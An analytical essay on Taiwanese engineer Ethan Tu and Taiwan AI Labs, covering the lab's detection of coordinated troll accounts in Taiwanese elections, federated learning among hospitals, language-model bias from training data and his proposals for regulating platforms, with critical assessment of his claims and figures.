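# Ethan Tu on democratic AI governance and cooperation among democracies

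## Who is Ethan Tu, and what threat does Tu say democracies face?

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) is a Taiwanese software engineer. As a student he founded PTT, which grew into Taiwan's largest online forum, and in 2017 he set up Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei. The lab builds medical AI and language models, and searches social media for fake accounts. Tu argues from this search that authoritarian states, above all China, use open platforms to turn democratic societies against themselves. He wants democracies to respond together, with AI that outsiders can check and rules that hold platforms responsible for the harm. He usually calls the Chinese campaigns cognitive warfare, a state's use of information manipulation to weaken another society's will or trust. Information manipulation is organised, disguised activity that aims to change what people believe, whether or not each message is false.

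Tu's argument has roots in PTT. In 1995, in his second year at National Taiwan University, he helped run its official bulletin board, a text-only forum. In a radio interview, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *國立教育廣播電臺【新聞真假掰】專訪杜奕瑾(台灣人工智慧實驗室創辦人)* (2022), he recalled that the university told the students to remove the nickname function after hearing that people were using nicknames to arrange one-night stands. Tu and his friends started their own boards instead, including PTT. PTT's users elect the moderators and can recall them, nobody can buy advertising, and everyone sees the same posts because no algorithm ranks them. Tu calls the principle "equality of voice". He handed the site to younger students in 2000. Public relations firms later used groups of accounts there to promote products, television shows and politics. Tu objects because this makes a paying client's message look like the opinion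 of many independent users.

Tu later worked at the US National Institutes of Health and then at Microsoft, where he directed AI research for the Asia-Pacific region and helped shape the voice assistant Cortana, according to Taiwan Frontlines' *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, a 2026 German Marshall Fund podcast. He told The Washington Times (2024) that he left because of Microsoft's business with China. Microsoft did not reply to the newspaper, so this explanation comes only from Tu.

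Taiwan AI Labs' funding is less clear. The Washington Times called the lab "privately funded" without naming donors. A month earlier, Taiwan's Central News Agency had called it "government-backed" in Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024). Both could be true if the lab takes private money and also works on government projects. Tu says it works closely with the central government on health data. The funding matters because the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has held the presidency since 2016, and much of what the lab publishes concerns attacks on the DPP.

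### Why Taiwan, and what Tu sees there

Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and wants unification, but Taiwanese opinion has moved the other way. The share of people who call themselves solely Taiwanese rose from 17.6 percent in 1992 to 62.8 percent in 2023, according to survey figures in DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024). Peaceful unification would therefore require Beijing to weaken that identity and find a friendly government in Taipei. Elections give Beijing an opening because the two big parties differ most over China. The DPP stresses Taiwan's separateness, while the Kuomintang (KMT) favours closer ties. The Thomson Foundation noted that in 2019 the V-Dem Institute named Taiwan the country most targeted by foreign disinformation campaigns.

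Tu thinks the campaigns follow a pattern that other democracies should recognise. He told Taiwan Frontlines that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, accounts claimed that Ukraine's government was corrupt and committing genocide in the east, and that NATO was causing the war. In Taiwan, he sees accounts that pose as Taiwanese and attack the government, or claim that American arms sales will bring war. He thinks the aim is to discredit a government at home and cut it off from its allies. He says the same pattern appeared in the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in 2023, and concludes that a monitoring system could warn of an invasion. He complained to The Washington Times that Americans wrongly see "the internet chaos" as "part of democracy."

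The evidence does not fully support the claim that online campaigns give early warning of war. Such campaigns preceded two wars, but the lab constantly finds hostile campaigns in Taiwan, and no invasion has followed. Early warning would require a sign that appears before an attack but not in an ordinary week.

### How Infodemic works

The lab runs its search on a platform called Infodemic. The platform collects news stories and public comments from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, PTT and other sites, and sorts them by event. Then it looks for coordinated behaviour, meaning accounts that appear, post and vanish together. For PTT, Tu described the measure in the 2022 radio interview. It is the phi coefficient, a standard statistic for how closely two yes-or-no facts go together. Take two accounts and a set of discussions. Let *a* be the number of discussions in which both comment, *b* and *c* the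 numbers in which only one or only the other does, and *d* the number in which neither does. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A value of 0 means that one account's presence in a discussion doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that the two always appear together. Tu said that ordinary users score about 0.02 and the suspicious groups 0.35. For example, if two accounts each commented in 50 out of 1,000 discussions, they would both comment in three or four of the same discussions at 0.02 and in about nineteen at 0.35.

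The lab also looks at other signals, such as working hours and repeated wording. During the first months of the war in Ukraine, it identified two groups of nearly a hundred accounts each on PTT. One was active from Monday to Thursday between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., the other on Wednesdays and Thursdays from 8 to 5. Many of these accounts had also appeared in the lab's 2021 study of Covid rumours.

Once it has the groups, the platform uses language models to cluster their comments into stories ("the DPP is pushing Taiwan towards war") and record whom each story attacks. The lab then compares the stories with the output of five Chinese state outlets, including the People's Daily and Xinhua.

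The lab does not judge whether a story is true. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾*, Tu calls it very dangerous to let AI decide that. He also gave a political reason at a Columbia University panel in March 2024, saying that people would attack fact-checking as a breach of free speech and argue over what a fact is, so it is better to disclose the manipulation (Focus Taiwan, *AI needed to combat disinformation as it moves to video*, 2024). His reasoning seems right, if limited, since a citizen may repeat Beijing's line in good faith and a true story can still spread through fake accounts. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta and OpenAI have also reported good results from looking at behaviour instead of content.

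Behaviour can also mislead. Tu put the odds of a 0.35 score at 1.9 in a million, which would hold if people chose their discussions at random, but supporters of one candidate gather under the same posts, and office workers comment at lunch. One "troll group" in the lab's election data, TikTok #74034, consists of three accounts that post around noon on weekdays and mostly cheer for the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je. Three fans on their lunch break would produce much the same pattern. A test on accounts with known owners would show how often the method misclassifies enthusiasts as inauthentic accounts, which pose as ordinary people but are run by an operator or a program.

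Generative AI makes fake accounts harder to detect. Tu says they used to lack a profile picture, but now they have timelines and reply to other users. He maintains that they can still be identified by their pattern of activity. That may be true of timing, but repeated wording is a weaker clue when a program can write the same message in a hundred versions.

### The cases

The best documented case is the presidential and legislative election of 13 January 2024, because the lab published its data. Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) covers the week from 30 December to 6 January. Its headline figures attribute 41,733 of 2,232,393 comments, or 1.87 percent, to 3,495 troll accounts. The body of the report gives smaller totals of 35,895 out of 1,488,050, or 2.4 percent. The activity was concentrated on a few pages. Troll groups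 wrote 20.92 percent of the comments on the Facebook page of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP, and 7.04 percent on the page of the DPP's candidate, Lai Ching-te, compared with 1.76 percent on the page of the KMT's Hou Yu-ih. The two largest Facebook groups scored 42.6 and 37.2 percent for similarity to Chinese state media.

At a December 2023 news conference covered by Taipei Times (2023), Tu said that state media had spent the autumn portraying the DPP as a party that would bring war, then switched in December to Taiwan's economic prospects and the possible end of a trade agreement with China. He said the troll groups changed topics at the same time. The lab found that 25 percent of the troll messages echoing state media warned of a Chinese military threat and 14.3 percent accused the United States of manoeuvring Taiwan into a war, according to GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's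 Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024).

Yet the same data include much activity that Beijing would not have ordered. The most active YouTube group in the second week of December promoted the DPP or attacked its opponents. The Facebook group that shared the most links, with 22 percent of all coordinated sharing, mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. When the defence ministry issued a national alert over a Chinese satellite launch, fake accounts used the alert to promote the government. These findings are more consistent with a market in which several sides use fake accounts than with a single Chinese operation, and the lab deserves credit for publishing them.

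As an example of offline harm, Tu told The Washington Times that malicious actors had set off panic buying during the 2023 egg shortage by spreading false content about egg imports. The lab's election report partly supports this. It found that a story about shortages of eggs, power and labour made up 28.2 percent of one PTT group's output in October 2023, but that figure doesn't measure the effect on shoppers. The shortage was also real. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Egg shortage in Taiwan sparks false claims about egg hoarding* (2023) traced it to bird flu, moulting hens and feed costs, with demand at about 24 million eggs a day and production at 22.6 million. In March 2023, the centre investigated a rumour that retired teachers and veterans had hoarded eggs and let them rot. The rumour targeted KMT supporters, and the centre traced it to one individual's story.

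Asked on the 2026 podcast for a case in which bots or synthetic media had measurably changed public behaviour, Tu recalled a rumour during the Covid pandemic that Taiwan was running out of toilet paper. He said the same story then surfaced in Japan, Australia and the United States, and he took this as a sign of one strategy. He gave no measurement, and his remark is the only evidence for this example. A rumour that spread by itself from country to country with the pandemic would have produced a similar pattern.

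According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【瑞薩紀錄片到華山】杜奕瑾談假訊息* (2023), Tu told a forum in March 2023 that only one in four online messages came from a real account when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022. He counted 2,581 coordinated accounts with 18,814 posts. If those posts made up three quarters of the total, the total was only about 25,000, far too few for everything people wrote online about the visit, so the ratio can at most describe a narrow sample. It also seems at odds with the 1.87 percent that the lab found in the last full week before a presidential election.

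### Who runs the accounts, and do they work?

In the 2022 interview, Tu was careful about blame. He said that a person whose views echo Beijing's is not necessarily in its pay, and that his lab was not the National Security Bureau and could not prove who paid whom. By March 2024 he was firmer. Focus Taiwan reported that the moderator at Columbia asked if anyone could trace the troll accounts to China. Tu answered yes, because the accounts echoed Chinese state media and many stressed China's military strength. He had earlier thought this kind of evidence insufficient. It shows that the accounts align with Beijing, but not that Beijing directs them. They could belong to sympathisers, people who make money from nationalist audiences, or the public relations firms that Tu says own some of them.

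Chinese state media also sometimes repeat stories that began in Taiwanese politics. On 2 January 2024 KMT legislators held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in a vaccine maker. By the lab's own account, troll groups on PTT took up the matter, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January. By 2026 such borrowing was common. Taipei Times (2026) described 460 videos featuring the KMT's leader, Cheng Li-wun, on 68 accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. When Chinese outlets reuse what Taiwanese politicians say, ordinary opposition voters may get high similarity scores.

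Attributing a campaign more reliably requires evidence beyond the content of its messages. Tu says the Twitter accounts that posed as Taiwanese and abused the head of the World Health Organization in 2020 followed Chinese politicians and media, which is hard to reconcile with their claimed identity. In a separate Facebook campaign, the researcher Puma Shen pointed to page managers in China, Hong Kong and Cambodia and to clumsy conversion from the mainland's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones. Even so, DFRLab's *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023) concluded that outsourcing leaves investigators to infer the culprit from tactics and content. This makes it hard to tell who ran a particular campaign, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether China runs any. Analysts writing in The Strategist, the site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, saw at least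 two China-based actors at work in the 2024 election, and Lin (2026), in *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts*, identified 294 coordinated Threads accounts ahead of the local elections of November 2026. It remains unclear how much of the activity that Infodemic flags comes from such actors.

The effect on voters is harder still to establish. Lai won in 2024, and the analysts in The Strategist judged that the interference had probably had minimal impact. His victory does not prove that, since he might have won by more without it. Taiwan News reported that Doublethink Lab, another Taiwanese research group, found Chinese interference on the rise but had trouble separating genuine opinion from manipulation and reached no conclusion about its influence. Tu's own evidence is that each coordinated post about Ukraine drew in about five times as many ordinary users, but this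 measures attention rather than influence, since people may have joined in to argue.

### The quarrel at home

Another view puts Taiwan's own divisions first. For *Fabricating the Facts*, Schneider (2026) interviewed 16 fact-checkers, analysts, officials and politicians in Taiwan in spring 2025, and at least 13 named polarisation as a fundamental risk. One fact-checker called it Taiwan's greatest vulnerability and said that each camp badly overestimates how extreme the other is on China. The interviewees' second complaint was that commercial social media reward anger and fear. They named China more often than any other source of manipulation, but said its operators mostly look for a quarrel the parties are already having and amplify one side, usually the one against the DPP. Interviews like these record what professionals believe, but cannot show how much of the damage each cause does.

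Tu largely agrees with Schneider about the platforms. In 2022 he blamed Facebook for shutting people into bubbles where arguments never converge, and he now says that companies earn money from fake traffic. They disagree about polarisation. Tu tends to treat public anger as a product of the campaigns, and calls the real users who take up a story and become angry or afraid its "victims". Schneider thinks the anger also has domestic causes, such as low pay and expensive housing, which would remain even if every fake account in Taiwan were exposed.

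Schneider also warns that the language of war can backfire, because it raises anxiety and may drive people with sincere pro-China views towards the actual adversary. Tu uses such language freely, but in 2022 he refused to call the accounts he studied a "cyber army" or "fifty-centers", Taiwanese slang for paid Chinese commenters, saying that this would be judging people before anyone had proof.

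## What does Tu want democracies to build and do together?

Tu's case for international cooperation began as a business proposal. At a technology association's annual meeting in Taipei in October 2018, he said that the trade war between the United States and China gave Taiwan a chance to show American companies what its engineers could do. As evidence of Taiwan's talent, he said that more than 1,000 Taiwanese had applied to his lab since April 2017. Taiwan News' *AI is key to shackles of business* (2018), which reported the speech, doesn't mention democracy or Chinese manipulation.

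The pandemic added the political argument that Taiwan could help despite its exclusion from the World Health Organization. National Taiwan Normal University's *Taiwan AI Labs Founder Ethan Tu*, a profile from the first year of Covid, presented the lab's work on the virus as proof. That year the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on AI policy, invited the lab to join. According to the lab's own history, it responded by promoting federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together by sharing model updates but not their raw data. The lab argued that this would protect privacy and human rights while still letting AI develop quickly.

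### What Tu asked, and of whom

Tu took his case to the United States in 2024, after Taiwan's election and before the American one. He told The Washington Times in February that the country was "being naive, including the citizens and the government," because Americans trusted in their own strength. He also blamed American technology companies, which he thinks are courteous to Beijing because they want Chinese business and like to appear neutral. That complaint is too broad, because Meta and Microsoft have teams that track such campaigns, though the teams may be too small or too timid. The heads of both teams were on the programme when Tu spoke at Columbia University in March, according to the agenda of Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

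At Columbia, Tu spoke on a half-hour panel about recent elections, alongside speakers from Argentina and the Central European think tank GLOBSEC. He described the troll accounts and recommended disclosure over fact-checking. Focus Taiwan's report on the panel includes no call for joint action.

In *Forum Q&A* (2024), an interview with the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic groups abroad, Tu also said that civil society groups working on manipulation anywhere should work with Taiwanese ones, which have long experience of it. He wanted governments to pass laws that encourage partnerships between public bodies and private organisations, but to leave the evaluation to independent civil society groups. He said the partners should also agree on open source code and give access to data that shows the effect of their work. Billion Lee, co-founder of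 the Taiwanese fact-checking service Cofacts, gave an example in the same interview. Cofacts publishes its code and an interface to its data, so a group abroad can use both without building its own.

Later in 2024, Tu spoke in Washington at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, hosted the event. According to the lab, Tu described two Taiwanese language models, TAIDE and TAME, and proposed cooperation using an "alliance-grade" version of FedGPT, the lab's own commercial language model, to detect manipulation and protect digital democracy.

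On the German Marshall Fund podcast of April 2026, Tu said that democracies "need to work together" to protect themselves, and described how troll accounts exploit free speech. In December 2026 he met journalists from Spanish-speaking Latin America in Taipei. *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026), in the Peruvian newspaper La Razón, reports that he called cognitive warfare Taiwan's biggest problem, but most of its account is about data. Tu warned companies that use ChatGPT or Bing that the AI learns their trade secrets and that they end up working for it without pay. This warning is too broad, because OpenAI and Microsoft sell business contracts that exclude customers' data from training. The data still passes through the provider's servers, though, which a hospital or bank may have good reason to avoid.

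### Shared warning

Tu has explained why democracies need a common warning system in more detail than how it would work. He argues that the same stories travel between countries, so a democracy that spots one early could alert the rest. When the podcast's hosts asked which defences Taiwan should invest in, he put real-time detection first. He said governments should then explain the manipulators' strategy to the public, much as they teach people to recognise a scam. He also wanted "the truth" and the statements of real people to spread faster than the false stories.

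The last request fits badly with the lab's refusal to judge whether a story is true. If Infodemic, its detection platform, identifies only suspicious behaviour, someone else has to choose which messages to amplify. In a country where the parties disagree about China, a government that chose the messages would soon be accused of promoting itself.

In 2023 the lab signed two memoranda with Lithuanian organisations, Turing College and the data company Oxylabs, covering exchanges of talent and AI tools to counter cognitive warfare. These are the closest thing to cross-border warning work in the lab's records. Lithuania is a sensible partner because it is a small democracy next to Russia, but a college and a company cannot commit their government. A working warning system would also need rules on what data the partners exchange and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

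### Chips and export controls

On chips, Tu mostly describes what Taiwan already does. He told the podcast that chip manufacturing is Taiwan's strength and that Taiwan has set up a campus in the United States to help build manufacturing capacity there. The plan for a trusted chip supply among allies comes from governments. BusinessWorld's *Taiwan must look to democracies not China for trade cooperation president says* (2026) reports that Taiwan and the United States signed statements in January 2026 on economic security and on Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of countries in the AI supply chain. At the group's second summit that June, US deputy secretary of state Christopher Landau said that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

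Tu thinks American limits on selling chips to China help in the short term but are bad for the United States in the long run. He argues that a Chinese company training a language model can easily get around the controls by renting computers in another country, but every drone or self-driving vehicle has to carry its own chip, so a shortage limits how many China can build. About the long term, Tu said only that China is developing its own chips, which are a couple of generations behind. Presumably he fears that the controls will create a competitor and that American firms will lose their market.

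The argument about renting is plausible. The argument about drones depends on which chips drones need. If older chips that Chinese factories can already make are good enough, controls on the most advanced chips won't slow drone production much.

Tu's figure for Taiwan's share of these chips has grown. In TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings*, a 2025 interview, he said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of AI chips in Taiwan. By December 2026, he was telling the Latin American journalists that Taiwan makes 100 percent of the advanced chips used in AI. Global Voices also put TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI requires at over 90 percent in 2024. The 100 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Tu's own remarks on the podcast about manufacturing in the United States and about China's homegrown chips. Taiwan dominates either way, but partners who want a secure supply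 need to know whether they have any alternative.

### How federated learning works

Federated learning is the most developed of Tu's proposals. Suppose three hospitals want a model that recognises pneumonia on X-rays, but none may give its patients' images to the others. They first agree on a common data format. A coordinator then sends each hospital the same starting model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital trains the model on its own images, which changes the parameters. It sends back the new parameters and the number of records it used, but not the images themselves. The coordinator averages the parameters, sends out the result as the new starting model, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

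The standard average gives each hospital a weight in proportion to its records. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ records and arrives at the value *w*ₖ for some parameter, and *n* is the total number of records, the shared value is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

If three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records arrive at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, the coordinator weights each value by that hospital's share of the records. The shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The coordinator does the same for every parameter in the model, and there may be millions.

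The choice of weights is political as well as statistical. With equal weights, the shared value would be about 0.37, much closer to what the smallest hospital found. Weighting by records makes sense if all the patients are alike, but if the small hospital serves an older rural population, the shared model may work poorly for its patients. Democracies that trained a model together would face the same choice. Under the usual formula, a country with 60 percent of the data would have 60 percent of the weight, and Taiwan would rarely have that large a share.

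### The hospital network and the X-ray model

Tu's main evidence that this works comes from Taiwanese medicine. He told Taiwan Frontlines that 92 percent of medical centres cooperate on a common data model and protocol, and that their experts can use the lab's "Federated machine box" to deploy their own applications. "Medical centre" is the top grade in Taiwan's hospital system, so the figure covers only the large teaching hospitals. Their agreement on a format is still an achievement, because federated learning requires one.

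During the pandemic, Tu said, the lab trained a model to identify Covid-19 using chest X-rays held at separate hospitals. According to the lab's history, its X-ray system for detecting pneumonia dates from 2020, and Taiwan's drug regulator authorised it for emergency use. The university profile from that time describes a more centralised arrangement, in which the system would assess a patient after the information had gone to the National Health Insurance Administration. Tu and the profile may be describing different stages, since a lab can train a model across hospitals and then run it centrally. Tu gave no accuracy figures and no comparison with a model trained on pooled images, so the example doesn't show how much performance, if any, the hospitals gave up for privacy.

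Tu also uses the word "federated" for other arrangements. FedGPT runs on a customer's own computers, which keeps the data on site but doesn't necessarily involve joint training. In the TaiwanPlus interview, he used "federated learning" to mean that people who donate their voices to a singing model get a share of the revenue. All of these arrangements give the data's owner some control, but only joint training across institutions gives several democracies a model that none could have built from its own data.

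### What the updates can reveal

Even if patient records never leave a hospital, the model changes it shares can reveal information in them. For example, suppose that a model predicts a patient's risk as *wx* + *b*, where *x* is the patient's age, and that a hospital trains it for one step on a single patient. If the prediction is off by *e*, standard training changes *b* by −η*e* and *w* by −η*ex*, where η is a fixed step size. Anyone who receives both changes can divide the change in *w* by the change in *b* to get *x*. If *b* falls by 0.01 and *w* by 0.62, the patient is 62 years old.

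Real updates mix many patients and many steps, which makes this much harder, though researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from the updates of image models trained on small batches. One defence, secure aggregation, encrypts the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum. Another, differential privacy, adds random noise to hide any one patient's contribution, though it makes the model somewhat less accurate. Tu mentioned neither on the podcast. The remaining risk may be acceptable for hospitals in one country under one privacy law, but it would be harder to accept among several countries, where the coordinator might be subject to a foreign government.

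### Whose views does the model express?

Tu's other reason for wanting local AI is that a model reflects whoever trained it. According to La Razón, he told the journalists that a language model gives the American view if asked in English and the Chinese view if asked in Chinese, and that answers also differ between Taiwan's traditional characters and the mainland's simplified ones. He said a Chinese model gives no answer about Tiananmen and describes Taiwan as a troublesome island that threatens stability.

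Training data is a plausible mechanism. Most of the Chinese text used to train ChatGPT and other leading models comes from the mainland's simplified-character web, according to TechNews' *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026), a summary of a Nikkei Asia article. An embarrassing example came in October 2023, when researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a chatbot built on Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. When asked in Chinese who led "our country", it named Xi Jinping, and it gave China's national day as Taiwan's. Global Voices reported that the model had been adapted with mainland datasets, with only the characters converted from simplified to traditional.

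That case supports Tu's broader point better than his rule about language. The chatbot wrote in Taiwan's script and was built on an American model, yet it gave Beijing's answers because of the data someone had added. Language, training data and the developer's instructions can each change an answer, and Tu's examples do not separate their effects. To do that, a researcher would ask several models the same questions in several languages. ChatGPT readily gives objections to American foreign policy when asked, contrary to Tu's claim that it offers almost nothing critical of the United States.

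Tu's account of Chinese law is partly right. He said that in China all data belongs to the state and every model's answers must follow the Party's guidelines. Rules from August 2023 do require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts the state or undermines national unity, as Global Voices described. But Chinese law does not make all data state property. The 2021 Data Security Law recognises people's and organisations' rights in data, though it also obliges them to cooperate when security agencies lawfully demand data. A foreign hospital would still have much the same practical worry, because a Chinese provider could not refuse such a demand.

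Taiwan's answer to the problem was TAIDE, the government's Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, which the National Science and Technology Council launched in April 2023. Its developers used text from Taiwanese government bodies, newspapers, universities and publishers. They built the 2024 versions on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 instead of creating their own underlying model. Taipei Times reported that the team released a version of Llama 3 ten days after Meta released the original, using data it had gathered over the previous year. Building on Llama was quick and cheap, and Academia Sinica's failure suggests that careful local data makes a difference. But TAIDE started with whatever Llama had learned from the data Meta chose, and Taiwan depended on Meta to keep publishing new models.

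FedGPT raises a similar question. Taiwan AI Labs (2025) reported that its model scored 81.4 out of 100 on a test of knowledge about Taiwan, against 44.3 for Qwen and 38.7 for DeepSeek, both Chinese models. The lab also reported less "Chinese ideological bias" than in Chinese or Western open-source models. It said it used "domain-adaptive pretraining", or further training of an existing model. The scores suggest that such training can shift a model's views. So a bank that installs FedGPT to keep its data in-house still gets a model whose views the lab has shaped.

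### Sovereignty and the alliance

Tu told the Latin American journalists that Taiwan's idea of technological sovereignty has five parts: the database, computation, infrastructure, governance and the model. La Razón does not define them, but reports the reasoning that a company that controls its own data can switch to a better model when one comes along and keep what makes it competitive. At a Taipei trade fair the year before, Tu had described the idea as "local data, local training, and local deployment", according to DIGITIMES's *Highlights of AI EXPO Taiwan 2025*.

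If every democracy insisted on controlling all five parts, there would be little left to build together. Taiwan itself doesn't control all five, as TAIDE shows. Tai Hao-chun (戴豪君), an associate professor at Shih Hsin University in Taipei, argues in 蘇 (2026), *AI 主權非「全都自己來」 臺灣以關鍵自主打造韌性生態鏈*, that the AI industry divides its work across the world and that no country needs to own everything from chips to models. He says Taiwan should instead work out where it is strong and weak, and secure the parts that matter most. This fits Tu's proposal quite well, because federated learning lets partners keep their data and share the model, though they would have to accept that the model is not fully theirs.

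Tu wants a federated learning alliance. In December 2026 he said that Taiwanese public bodies supported its creation, with the backing of President Lai and the economics minister, and La Razón presented Taiwan as the first country with such an alliance. But according to the lab's own history, it founded a Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance in 2021 with seven government agencies, including the ministries of health, economic affairs and culture. An undated speaker page from Taiwan's Public Television Service lists Tu as the alliance's head. The new plan may be an expansion or a relaunch of the 2021 alliance.

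It is also not an alliance of democracies so far. The founding agencies are all Taiwanese, and the lab describes its purpose as uniting a "national AI team" and promoting its solutions worldwide. That is an export strategy, close to what Tu proposed in 2018. In his public appeals he mentions a licence fee for FedGPT, but he has not said which countries would join a common system, who would pay for it, who would run the averaging, or what would happen if a member's government turned authoritarian.

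The lab has an interest in this advice because it develops federated software and sells FedGPT to the hospitals, banks and public bodies that Tu urges to keep their data at home. Tu told the NED that his organisations measure success by impact instead of profit, and the lab calls itself nonprofit, but a nonprofit also needs customers and influence. In the same interview, he advised letting independent groups evaluate such partnerships and giving access to data that shows their impact, but FedGPT's scores on Taiwan and on Chinese bias come from the lab itself.

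## How does Tu think platforms and AI should be regulated?

Tu argues that platforms profit from information manipulation but refuse to take responsibility for it. He told Taiwan Frontlines in April 2026 that fake accounts and fake traffic bring the companies revenue, and that as manipulation increases, the Taiwanese government has to spend more on advertisements to tell people what is really happening.

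In his 2024 interview with the National Endowment for Democracy, Tu said the companies avoid blame by calling AI a black box and denying responsibility for what it does, then saying the algorithm is confidential when someone asks how it works. He thinks companies that claim to defend free speech in this way really protect "the right of information manipulation." The black-box excuse is weak because, although engineers often can't explain why a system recommended one particular video, they know what they trained it to maximise and can test how often it recommends posts from fake accounts. A company could publish that goal and the test results without giving away its code.

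There is strong evidence that platforms profit from fraudulent advertising. In internal documents from late 2024, described by Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year to the company. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to likely scammers who fell below that threshold. Meta had also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, according to Cavaglieri, in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*. DIGITIMES reported that Meta's internal policy did not allow anti-scam work to reduce revenue by more than 0.15 percent. Meta denied tolerating scams and said that in 18 months it had removed 134 million such advertisements and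 user complaints had fallen by 58 percent. Meta's figures and the leaked documents could both be accurate, since a company can remove many scams and still stop when removal becomes expensive.

Political manipulation seems to earn platforms much less than scams do. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a network from China that posed as Taiwanese, attacked the ruling party and paid Meta about $15,000 for advertising before Meta shut it down. Troll accounts that only write comments pay nothing. They may keep real users on the site for longer, which would let the platform sell more advertising, but Tu gave no figure for this. Greed is therefore a better explanation for why a platform would tolerate scammers than for why it would tolerate Chinese trolls. The cost of looking for trolls may matter more.

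### Project Lutein

Tu also accuses Facebook of removing too much. In 2021 his lab, Taiwan AI Labs, started Project Lutein to study whether social media companies moderate content neutrally. The project used a browser plug-in called the *Social Media Censorship Research Tool*. According to its download page, the plug-in shows Facebook users which of their own public posts the company has blocked or removed, and adds those posts to a public dataset. Tu said that many users found removals they had not known about.

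He presented the main results at a forum in March 2023, Taiwan FactCheck Center reported. Tu said Facebook had wrongly removed 98 percent of the posts and that only 1.6 percent involved misinformation. About 23 percent were favourable to Taiwan and 35 percent were critical of China. Common subjects included Taiwan's success against Covid, the Hong Kong protests and security problems at the Chinese company Huawei.

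These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The contributors were volunteers, and people who suspect censorship are the most likely to install such a tool. The download page lists 139 users and a last update in April 2022, though more people may have used it earlier. Tu had also made a narrower claim in 2022, when he told Taiwan FactCheck Center that 98 percent of the posts were neither misinformation nor hate speech. Facebook also has rules against spam, nudity and other content, so those posts could still have broken its rules. The 35 percent figure does not prove bias against critics of China either, because a neutral moderator would produce the same figure if 35 percent of everything the volunteers wrote criticised China.

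According to a Taipei Times opinion piece by the legal scholar Chiang Ya-chi, Facebook restricted Tu for 30 days in 2021 after he shared an article of hers with the comment "Welcome to Project Lutein". The article was about Chen Yen-chang, a YouTuber who said that Facebook had restricted him for 30 days after he posted in support of Taiwanese independence. The timing of Tu's restriction is suspicious, but Chiang did not report Facebook's reason for it. In October 2021, Taipei Times reported that Facebook had banned Chen for 30 days over a vulgar insult to Chinese people, which it deemed hate speech. It is unclear whether this was the restriction Chen had described.

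Tu wants to know where the people who review Taiwanese posts work, what their backgrounds are and how anyone can check them for bias. He said in 2022 that Facebook might be innocent, and that the bias could come from staffing decisions it made for commercial reasons. Chiang claimed that most of Facebook's Chinese-language moderators are Chinese nationals. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites a Facebook policy manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts are in Singapore, but their location doesn't establish their nationality. In 2025 former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams alleged that the company had used a system in Taiwan and Hong Kong that sent any post with more than 10,000 views to a "chief editor", and that Chinese officials had helped design it. Taipei Times reported that Meta's Simon Milner called this false and said the company had never censored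 Taiwanese users at Beijing's request.

Tu wants outside researchers to be allowed to examine the posts Facebook removed and the rules behind the removals. He once appealed a decision himself, and Facebook rejected the appeal so quickly that he doubted anyone had looked at it carefully. His demand is reasonable even if Lutein's numbers are unsound. Only Facebook can draw a random sample of everything it removes. That sample, with the reason for each removal, would show far more than posts from volunteers can.

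### From disclosure to removal

In 2022 Tu warned that platforms could censor people in the name of fighting falsehood. In a radio interview that Taiwan FactCheck Center published that August, he accepted that platforms have to rank posts and stop false ones from spreading, but wanted third parties to be able to verify how they do it. He would ask suspicious accounts to prove again that a human runs them, without collecting personal data, rather than delete them. 吳 and 陳's write-up of the interview, *#俄烏資訊戰 「PTT創世神」杜奕瑾談社群「協同性行為」管制措施*, stresses that he wanted to restrain bought or improperly amplified speech and leave opinion free. He even accepted paid propaganda if it was labelled, because he considered openly taking money to praise Russia and smear Ukraine to be a freedom.

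At Columbia in March 2024, Tu presented disclosure as Taiwan's alternative to fact-checking and content moderation. Two years later he told Taiwan Frontlines, "I actually support the regulation. Just like the EU." He said platforms should remove as much information manipulation as possible, and that governments should tax those that don't. He compared manipulation to carbon dioxide, which a country taxes if it wants a clean environment.

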